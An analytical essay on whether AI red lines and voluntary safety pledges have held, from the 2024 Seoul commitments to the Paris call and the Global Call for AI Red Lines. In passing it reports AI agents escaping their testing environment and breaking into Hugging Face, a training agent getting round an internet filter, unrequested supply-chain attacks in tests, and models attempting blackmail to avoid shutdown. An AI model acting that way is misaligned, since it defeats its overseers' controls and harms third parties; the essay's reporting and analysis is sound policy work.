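*The Lemoine Effect*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI, describes a related mechanism. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for saying that the company's chatbot was sentient. On this account, the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, others rightly dismiss it, and it is then hard for anyone to raise it again, even when the technology has caught up. Unlike in Manheim's argument, the damage comes from a premature alarm and doesn't require anyone to have ignored a real breach.

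The Fudan papers look like a good example of the Lemoine effect. They reported an early and fairly mild form of self-replication, and critics had sensible reasons to dismiss it. If the effect is strong, it should now be harder to interest people in a more serious case. Nobody has tested this for self-replication. But governments and the press still reacted strongly to the break-ins of 2026, so here too new evidence of danger seems to have outweighed an earlier false alarm.

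That counts against the strong form of Manheim's claim too. But the scientists' own lines have moved in a way that supports him. The 2024 lines on copying, hacking and deception forbid abilities. By 2025 the group was asking for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take. A system able to copy itself would still meet that standard as long as it didn't do so. The London declaration also treats hacking ability as something to contain. This looks a lot like moving the sign on the reservoir. It may also be an improvement, since outsiders can check an action more easily than an ability, and the Fudan dispute showed how much a test of ability depends on the program around the model. The sequence of events alone can't show which explanation is right.

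Von Wendt's claim works better as advice than as an inference. The Beijing lines failed for the reasons he would expect, because they did not tell any particular person what to do and nobody had agreed to enforce them. A rule that no developer may release a model until an outside laboratory has tested whether it can copy itself would have made clear who had to comply, and Meta or Alibaba could have been asked in 2024 whether they had. But if every failure only proves that people need better lines, no failure could count against drawing them. The comparison with murder also assumes enforcement, which the Beijing lines lacked. Criminal law remains credible despite murders because police and courts usually act on them.

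Manheim and von Wendt disagree mainly about what to do while nobody is willing to enforce red lines. Manheim would stop drawing them until someone is willing, while von Wendt would continue because he thinks that openly ignoring a line at least sends a signal. In the Beijing case, that signal reached few people. Von Wendt wants lines that governments agree on and enforce, but the signatories already asked for that in 2024, so repeating the request would be another demand.

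## The thresholds companies promised at the Seoul summit

Von Wendt wanted red lines that govern what people decide, such as whether to train or release a model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, 16 AI companies drew some for themselves. They promised to work out how much risk was too much, and to stop if they could not stay below that level. The British and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit, could not punish a company that carried on. But each company was both the issuer of a line and its target, so customers, staff, investors and regulators could punish it for breaking its word, much as voters might punish a president for breaking his.

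### What the companies and the ministers signed

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024) contains the companies' promises. The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, xAI and Zhipu. Others joined later, including the chipmaker Nvidia.

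Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the dangers of its most advanced models. The framework had to describe the threshold at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it, and what the company would do to stay below that threshold. According to the UK government, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. They had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their thresholds.

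*Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, notes that each company decides for itself what is intolerable, though governments could comment "as appropriate". A company could therefore comply by choosing a threshold that its models would not reach for years. The commitments name no penalty for a company that crosses its own threshold or never sets one.

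Ministers signed a separate statement the next day. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), as published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 27 countries and the European Union. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

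The ministers agreed to develop shared thresholds for "severe risks". Their examples included a model that helps people make biological or chemical weapons and one that evades human oversight by copying itself without explicit human approval, which is close to the first Beijing line. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes countries signing up to develop proposals over the coming months. They did not promise to adopt or enforce any threshold, although the headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described the agreement as setting red lines.

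### Who published a framework

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list of published frameworks. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, the list included 12 companies, ten of them from the original 16. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published theirs when they signed in Seoul. Naver published later in 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published in February 2025, and xAI posted a draft on 10 February, the day the Paris summit opened.

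So many companies publishing at once suggests that they were responding to the deadline. But publishing a document takes little effort, and they had nine months to do it.

METR's list did not include IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. Inflection had a partial excuse, since Microsoft had hired most of its staff before the summit. The others seem to have faced few consequences for being late. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, and Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong the following January. The United States had put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025, but that was before the deadline, and it cited Zhipu's help to the Chinese military.

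xAI's draft applied only to future models that it had not yet begun to develop. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months and then missed that date too, as a watchdog called the Midas Project pointed out. The final version appeared in August 2025. In July, when xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it in public. The same month the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, on the same terms as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had all published frameworks.

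The most organised attempt to punish a company concerned Google, which had published its thresholds on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took weeks to publish the model's safety documentation. That August, 60 British politicians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the transparency promise in the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping the commitments. Anybody could check the delay by comparing the release date with the date the documentation was published, but it would have been harder for people outside Google to check whether Gemini had crossed a risk threshold.

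### What the frameworks promised

The published thresholds vary a great deal. Meta said it would stop developing a model that could uniquely enable one of a list of catastrophes if Meta could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" excludes a model that only makes a catastrophe easier. In its final framework, xAI said it would deploy models that lied less than half the time on a benchmark of lying under pressure.

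The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A High model needed adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needed them during development. For hacking, a model counts as Critical if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

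Several companies also made exceptions to their promises. OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and by 2025 Anthropic's policy had a similar clause. Each clause is sensible on its own, because a company that stops while everyone else continues may not make the world any safer. But together they allow the least careful leading company to free the others from their promises, even if it never signed anything itself.

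### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company committed to pause training whenever its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. For a while the policy visibly affected what the company did. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic put stricter protections on a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons.

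Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. The company also argued that governments had shown little interest in regulating AI, and that no company could meet some of the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic instead committed to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals that outsiders could judge it against.

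In February, Anthropic announced that it might go on to develop a model whose risks it considered intolerable. This looks like a departure from the Seoul commitments, though it would become a breach only if Anthropic developed such a model. The companies in Seoul were free to choose their thresholds, but they all agreed to stop if they could not stay below them, and the text makes no exception for a company that is behind its competitors.

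By Schelling's stricter definition, Anthropic never made a promise at all, because it could release itself.

Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that he worried about danger building up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Manheim has the same worry about red lines. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* treated the change as the end of an era for such pledges, but there is little sign that anyone else penalized Anthropic for it.

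Anthropic's annualised revenue was $14 billion that month and more than $65 billion by the end of July, according to an unnamed source quoted by Reuters. Customers might have spent even more if Anthropic had kept its promise, but any lost revenue was too small to matter to a company growing that fast. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September is the best-known departure over safety, though his complaint covered much more than one policy.

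The timing makes it hard to tell whether the change hurt Anthropic even slightly. The company was in a dispute with the Pentagon that same week, and the dispute won it admirers who may not have noticed the change. The only clear case that year of an outsider punishing Anthropic over a red line was the Pentagon's response to the company keeping one.

In August 2026, after the break-ins by its agents, Anthropic halted external hacking evaluations and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. It was no longer bound by a promise to pause, so it must have had other reasons, such as fear of another break-in. The old policy might have led to a longer pause, but a company evidently can stop without having promised to.

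### OpenAI releases a model it calls Critical

OpenAI's threshold was tested more directly, because the company declared that one of its models had crossed it. The events all happened within two months of 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, was at the Critical level for hacking, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls |
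| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, for two weeks |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest planned training run |
| 1 September | Declared Astra its first model at the Critical level for hacking |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra to selected customers |
| By 25 September | Paused training, and any use of tools, for its most capable models after an agent got round its internet filter |
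| 28 September | Had shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the *Wall Street Journal* |

OpenAI had promised to halt at the Critical threshold only until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 3 September it could say that it had them, so it could argue that it kept its word. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers may use its full abilities. The Seoul commitments also allow a company to deploy a dangerous model if safeguards bring the remaining risk below its threshold.

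But OpenAI also decided when to declare the threshold crossed. It made the declaration two days before the release, when the safeguards were ready. A rule that halts work on the day of a declaration barely constrains a company that can finish the work first. However, OpenAI did not use this freedom fully, since it paused some of the work more than three weeks before it was sure.

It is harder to say whether the safeguards were good enough. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in late September that a pre-release version of Astra had carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The institute had switched off the filters that OpenAI relies on to block hacking, so the test shows how much depends on those filters but not whether they work.

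The incident behind the September pause is more awkward for OpenAI, because a model at the Critical level is supposed to have adequate safeguards while the company is still training it. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then took the further steps shown in the table. It kept its promise to halt work when safeguards failed, but the agent had already got around them.

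Customers don't seem to have minded the release. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, compared with reports of more than $40 billion in mid-August. Bloomberg reported that investors were discussing a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Regulators and politicians were more hostile, but mostly about other matters. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported that it had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

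OpenAI's clearest losses came from holding back. It lost weeks of training in August and more in September, and it gave up the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorisation in internal tests. Audience-cost theory requires the opposite, that a company lose more by breaking its word than by keeping it.

### Rewriting a promise is cheaper than breaking it

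Suppose a company would lose 10 units of value by stopping work on a model, because its rivals would overtake it, and 12 by breaking its pledge outright, because people would trust it less. If those were its only choices, the company would stop, and the pledge would have worked. But if it could also rewrite the pledge beforehand, with reasons, and lose only 3, it would do that, and nobody would ever observe the loss of 12.

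The numbers are invented, but survey respondents likewise forgave a president who backed down and gave a reason. The result is another selection effect. Companies will rewrite the promises that are most expensive to keep before they have to break them, so a list of broken promises will be short and make companies look more reliable than they are.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, could change the first of these costs. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The state can therefore now enforce a framework that a company wrote voluntarily in 2024. In February the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this law by releasing an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this, saying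 the requirement did not apply to that model.

A company that weakens its framework only has to publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. Because the law penalizes breaking a framework but not rewriting it, it makes rewriting more attractive. The $1 million penalty is also small for a company like Anthropic, which takes in that much about every eight minutes at $65 billion a year.

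A promise would be stronger if the company's threshold were slow or hard to change. For example, the company could announce that any change will take effect only after a year, or that an outside body must approve it. The Seoul signatories did not have to do either.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All six companies had signed the Seoul commitments, though Nvidia joined late. The accord fits on one page, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

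Much of the text appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including controls to ensure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
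3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The promise companies made in Seoul to stop is gone. A company that finds a serious problem must fix it, but may keep training and selling the model in the meantime. There is no threshold either, although the clause on hacking comes close to one. After the summer's break-ins, everybody would recognise another break-in as what the controls were supposed to prevent. Even then, a company could say that it had installed the controls it promised and that they had failed.

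The accord's use of auditors is an improvement on Seoul, where the companies only had to explain how, if at all, they involved outsiders. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, so each company presumably picks its own auditor and method. That may still produce honest audits, as it often does in accounting, but auditors there face lawsuits and can lose their licences. The accord has no similar penalties for AI auditors.

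The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed includes no sanctions. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies accepted that it may one day make sense to turn the accord's steps into law.

Two weeks later, about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to oversee how developers contain models capable of cyberattacks. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), they argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. Again, the people making the demand had no power to enforce it, and nobody could enforce the promises that prompted it.

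### The Paris call

President Emmanuel Macron of France convened the next agreement on 9 November 2026, with about 50 participants, many of them on video. Published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies. The next day, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new signatures, which may explain part of the difference.

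OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed Macron's Paris Call. So did Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into that July. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), and xAI is not listed in either group.

The signatories cite the Seoul commitments as groundwork but do not ask whether anybody kept them. Mistral, which was missing from METR's list after the Seoul deadline, signed the new text without having to explain what it had done about the earlier commitments.

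The developers promised to install "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", including during training. They didn't commit to using these mechanisms, since nobody defined the danger that would oblige them to. OpenAI's pauses that summer suggest that a company can already stop if it wants to.

| | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 | Paris, November 2026 |
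|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Each company sets its own | None | None |
| Promise to stop | Not to develop or deploy if risk stays intolerable | None | To have a means of shutting models down |
| Outside check | Companies explain any role for outsiders | Independent auditor | Independent evaluators "where appropriate", and national authorities |
| Deadline | February 2025 | None | None |
| Sanction | None | None | None |

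Libnanews (2026) also noted that the French communiqué had no timetable or sanctions, and the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked enforcement power. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* said it was unclear how anyone would enforce the declaration.

The Paris text is stronger than the other two in one respect. Its signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities. A country with a law, such as any member of the EU, could attach a penalty to this, but a country without one adds nothing by signing. The governments also promised to provide confidential channels where employees of AI companies can raise concerns without fear of retaliation, and people will be able to check whether they do.

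According to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants agreed on the urgency of results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian version, posted the same day, omits verification. The difference suggests that governments weigh the wording of even texts like this carefully, though the Canadian version may only be an earlier draft.

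### What the governments paid

The ministers who met in Seoul promised to work towards shared thresholds in time for the Paris summit of February 2025. According to TVC News, that summit was supposed to define red lines but "went the other way". CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes how the French hosts moved the emphasis from safety to the adoption of AI. The summit's declaration set no thresholds. It favoured "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, and 58 countries signed it, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025).

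The United States and Britain refused to sign even the Paris summit's statement. Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity. *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, an opinion piece in Deccan Herald, called the goals hazy and the American objections "mind-boggling". Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity.

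Hardly any of this criticism was about a broken promise. The ministers had undertaken to develop proposals, and a government can always say it is still developing them. Most of the people who had made the promise were also gone. Rishi Sunak and Yoon Suk Yeol, who hosted the Seoul summit, were both out of power by the Paris meeting. Sunak had lost an election, and the South Korean parliament had impeached Yoon for declaring martial law. President Biden, whose administration had joined the ministers' statement, had left office three weeks earlier. Voters can't punish a leader for abandoning a threshold if he has already lost power for another reason, and his successor can say the promise was not his own.

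Macron is the exception, because he was president throughout. France signed the ministers' statement in 2024, hosted the summit that dropped the thresholds in 2025, and asked companies for new commitments on the same dangers in 2026. He is the government leader we would most expect to have suffered an inconsistency cost. CeSIA complained in November 2026 that the new text was weak, but it could have made that complaint about any host. French law also bars Macron from running again in 2027, so voters could not have done much to punish him.

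The American government has made it harder for companies to keep this kind of promise. Until October 2026 the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, Reuters reported in its article on the 400 scientists. A company that had promised outside testing would have had to explain why the British testers had not seen its model, and could truthfully have cited the government's block.

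## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and its deadline of December 2026

Ministers at the 2024 Seoul summit promised to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, but the next summit, in Paris, set none. In September 2025 campaigners issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to reach an international agreement on limits for AI, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. As of late November 2026, with about five weeks left, governments have not reached one.

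### What the campaign asked for

The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the call on 22 September 2025 at a UN meeting for the organisation's 80th anniversary. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, which works on AI governance, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded. According to the press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed the call. By the end of July 2026 the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, listed more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

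The highest-ranking politicians who signed have left office. A few serving legislators signed, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety legislation, and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU AI Act through the European Parliament. They can vote on laws but can't conclude a treaty. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals, so their signatures commit neither company. Zhipu signed as an organisation, under its newer name, Z.ai. It had missed the 2025 deadline for publishing the thresholds it promised in Seoul, but signing the call was easier because it asks governments to act.

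The Global Call for AI Red Lines sets a deadline of December 2026 but names no consequence for governments that ignore it. It warns that people will find it harder to keep control of AI "in the coming years", but that is too vague for anyone to check on a particular day. Its website describes how an agreement would be enforced. Governments would license and audit advanced systems and punish violations severely, and an international body would check that everyone complied. These measures would only begin after an agreement, so they can't put pressure on governments to make one.

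### Why the call names no line

The campaign's website gives ten examples of red lines, from keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions to banning systems that people could not shut down immediately. The campaign endorses none in particular and leaves the wording to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues".

The call is much easier to sign because it doesn't word the red lines. Its supporters include the former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the campaign group PauseAI and several employees of the companies that PauseAI protests against. They would have struggled to agree on a sentence about self-replication. People worried about children's chatbots and people worried about extinction can both support the call as it stands. The organisers also avoid Manheim's complaint that AI has already crossed nearly every plausible line, since AI can't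 cross a line that hasn't been written.

But for the same reason, nobody can accuse a developer of a breach. People can only test whether governments reach an agreement in time, and the campaign has published two standards for that. The first, in the call itself, is red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The second, at the end of the website's plan for 2026, is either a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes some red lines and invites negotiations, or a statement by willing ministers that launches negotiations on a treaty. Governments could therefore meet the second standard in December by only starting the work that the first requires them to finish. The UN's deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons became ambiguous in the same way once it was clear that governments would miss it.

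| Step in the campaign's plan for 2026 | Position in late November |
|---|---|
| February: states endorse the first red lines at India's AI summit | The campaign's own list of achievements mentions a workshop in Delhi but no endorsement |
| The UN's scientific panel on AI publishes a brief on red lines | A paper from the panel deals with testing AI in local languages |
| July: a UN dialogue in Geneva sets out clear red lines | Guterres has stressed that 111 of the countries there had never joined a discussion of AI before |
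| December: a resolution or ministerial statement opens the way to a treaty | Some governments have asked UN members to "explore" a new institution |

The second and third entries on the right come from Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. The panel may have written about red lines elsewhere, but the plan is clearly well behind.

The campaign's own account is more optimistic. It says it has worked with diplomats from more than 20 countries and held six workshops, and that the same six concerns "surfaced independently" at all of them: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. But the participants had accepted invitations to discuss red lines, so "independently" is an overstatement. It is also easier to agree that hacking is a danger than to say exactly what AI must not do, as the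 Beijing signatories found.

The website's section on what has happened since the launch includes a false claim that Premier Li Qiang of China, Vice President Vance and Pope Francis have all supported binding international guardrails. Francis died five months before the launch, and Vance had spoken against heavy regulation at the Paris summit.

### Whether fifteen months could have been enough

The December 2026 deadline was not absurd in 2025, though it looks hopeless now. The Call's website cites the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines as proof that smaller powers and campaigners can make binding law when the largest military powers refuse to join. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited other governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 and sign a ban. He had no agreed text, and the United States, Russia and China never signed, but 122 states signed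 on schedule.

Axworthy had two advantages that the Global Call lacks. He was a minister, so he could host the signing himself and would have been embarrassed if nobody came. He was also asking for a ban on one kind of weapon that every army could recognise.

The mine ban also works no matter which countries join, because each member destroys its own mines. But a country without a leading AI developer can sign a red line and have nothing of its own to stop. It could refuse to buy a system that crossed the line, or keep it off the market, but the call says little about either option.

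### Türk's speech and the call from Finland and Norway

On 7 September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked the countries that host AI developers, or supply them, to agree on international red lines. He told the Human Rights Council that everybody accepts the need to govern AI, "but where is the action?" Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, reports that he also called an AI "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off.

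Türk's version can be tested. OpenAI's agents had escaped their testing environment in July, and several laboratories had published evaluations in which models attempted something like blackmail. He named no penalty and has no power to impose one. But by then, 15 US state attorneys general had demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face break-in be kept. They did not need a red line to begin, because they can investigate under ordinary law.

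Two weeks later Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a joint appeal. The official text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Two were from Finland, and three countries signed through their foreign ministers. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes Singapore as the only Asian country involved, although the official list includes Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. By November the total was 32 states and the Commission, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

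The leaders asked companies for mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses capability thresholds. The text does not contain the phrase "red line" or the end-2026 date, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it specifies no thresholds.

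The leaders called on all UN members, including their own countries, to explore the idea. Twenty governments could instead have announced that they would start negotiating with one another, which would have met the easier of the Global Call's two standards. Because the leaders only made a demand, nobody can accuse them of breaking a promise if the exploration leads nowhere. Scientists who make demands avoid inconsistency costs in the same way.

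The evidence that the Global Call influenced them is weak. The campaign's workshops drew representatives from eight governments, counting the EU as one. Of these, the EU, Canada, Denmark and Singapore signed at launch, while Britain, Brazil, India and Japan did not. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre instead said the initiative was a response to concerns raised by people at AI companies. The initiative's text also refers to AI systems that had broken into real computer systems.

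Campaigners responded politely but wanted more. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed leaders' appeals at the UN that week and asked for practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). His colleague Brakel (2026) replied to the Finnish and Norwegian text in *We must pressure AI companies*, asking for immediate limits on AI that improves itself.

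In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, says politicians have lost control of the AI companies and mistake this for losing control of the technology. He says a worldwide agreement would take years, but the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing the EU's existing rules and the laws against hacking. He thinks the threat of prison for executives, or of fines in the billions, would quickly end the companies' recklessness. His objection also applies to the Global Call. If he is right, governments already have enforceable limits and lack only the will to use them, which a new agreement would not give them.

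In his speech to the General Assembly that week, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulating AI, according to El Cronista's *AI experts demand independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms*.

### A second statement from the same organisers

On 24 September 2026, three months before their deadline, two of the Global Call's three organisers published a new appeal. CeSIA and The Future Society co-wrote the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) with AI Safety Connect, a group that brings diplomats and AI researchers together. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

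| | Global Call, 2025 | Statement on self-improvement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Unacceptable risks of every kind | Mainly AI that improves itself |
| Line | None | Limit self-improvement until it is safe |
| What governments should do | Reach an agreement on red lines, with enforcement | Open negotiations on thresholds and on an authority to verify them |
| Date | End of 2026 | "Now" |
| Signatories | More than 200 people and 70 organisations at launch | 9 people and 22 organisations after four days |

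The new statement is more useful because it is narrower, so a government that receives it knows what to worry about first. It is also stricter in one way than the Beijing line on self-improvement. A company could respect the Beijing line by having an executive approve each step, but the 2026 statement would limit self-improvement even with that approval. Developers would have to show an independent authority that their systems were safe, including systems that only their own staff use.

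The statement is weaker than the Global Call on timing. It mentions that the Global Call "asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026", but doesn't repeat the demand or say whether it expects governments to meet it. It instead urges them to open negotiations "now", which was the smaller goal in the campaign's own plan and gives them no deadline to miss.

The organisers still want international thresholds and someone to verify them, though their demand is weaker than before. They complain that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and they suggest building the common threshold from the ones companies already use. That might be quicker than starting from nothing. But the Global Call's website had cited OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking as a red line already in operation, and in September OpenAI released a model at that level after deciding for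 itself that the safeguards were adequate.

The shorter list of signatories fits the idea that precise demands attract fewer people, but it is weak evidence. The organisers of the Global Call may have spent months collecting names before the launch, while the 2026 count is from the statement's fourth day. Harsher demands have also found supporters. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records an appeal to stop work on the most advanced AI worldwide.

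The organisers may also have become less sure that the world needs a single agreement. At the launch in 2025 they said that separate national efforts would not be enough because AI crosses borders. A year later Nick Moës, who heads The Future Society, said at AI Safety Connect's conference that rules in California and the EU were already leading multinational companies to change their models everywhere, because training a leading model costs so much that a company would rather meet the strictest standard than build a version for each country. If he is right, a strict law in one large market, enforced through courts and fines, would achieve much of what the organisers want. But companies can also leave a feature out of one market, or release a model there later, and that costs far less than training another one.

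### The scientists' letter of October

The letter that scientists published on 13 October, two weeks after the White House accord, was more concrete. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports 463 signatories from 34 countries. They want developers to "air gap" any model capable of serious hacking, which means cutting it off from outside networks, until there are standard, safer ways to connect it. The international body they propose would write those standards, record every containment failure and eventually publish the records.

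The air gap may be the easiest to check of all the lines that scientists have drawn for AI, because an inspector with access to the building could find out whether a model can reach the internet. But the restriction is meant to last until the new body has approved something better, and that body doesn't exist. If governments never create it, a company that obeyed the letter would have to keep its best models offline permanently while its rivals sold agents that can browse and send email. No company will accept that voluntarily, and the letter includes no penalty.

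Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He thinks the recent incidents came mostly from engineering mistakes and do not show that AI threatens human existence, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*. He may well be right, but a letter about containment standards is mostly a request for better engineering.

The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters a few days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of rogue AI, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Her position makes a new agreement less likely, because the EU is the largest likely enforcer to have shown any interest in one. If a rogue system causes harm in Europe and the Act has no effect, critics will also be able to cite her earlier assurance.

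### Shenzhen and Bridgetown

In November Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The Finnish and Norwegian text, which China did not sign at its launch, uses almost the same phrase as Xi. His call required no concession, since no government is arguing against human control of AI. Trump's rejection of global regulation matters more to developers, because most leading developers are American and now know that their government does not plan to join a global agreement.

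The UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. Guterres asked governments to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The same day, he told reporters that the call from Bridgetown was for states "to begin discussions" on such a framework (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). So this deadline, too, can be read as one for finishing the framework or for starting talks on it.

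According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, the framework would bring together shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Gill had said beforehand that it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, and that countries would use it to build their own safety arrangements. Berliner Zeitung described the hosts' closing declaration as a political appeal and found no sign that Washington or Beijing had made any commitments.

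Guterres is asking for less than the Global Call did, by a date about eleven months later. That date falls well into the term of his successor, whom UN members have yet to choose. He has promised to advise that person to make AI a priority, but the new Secretary-General can decline the advice. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of Secretary-General is critical, partly for this reason. Marc Rotenberg signed the Global Call.

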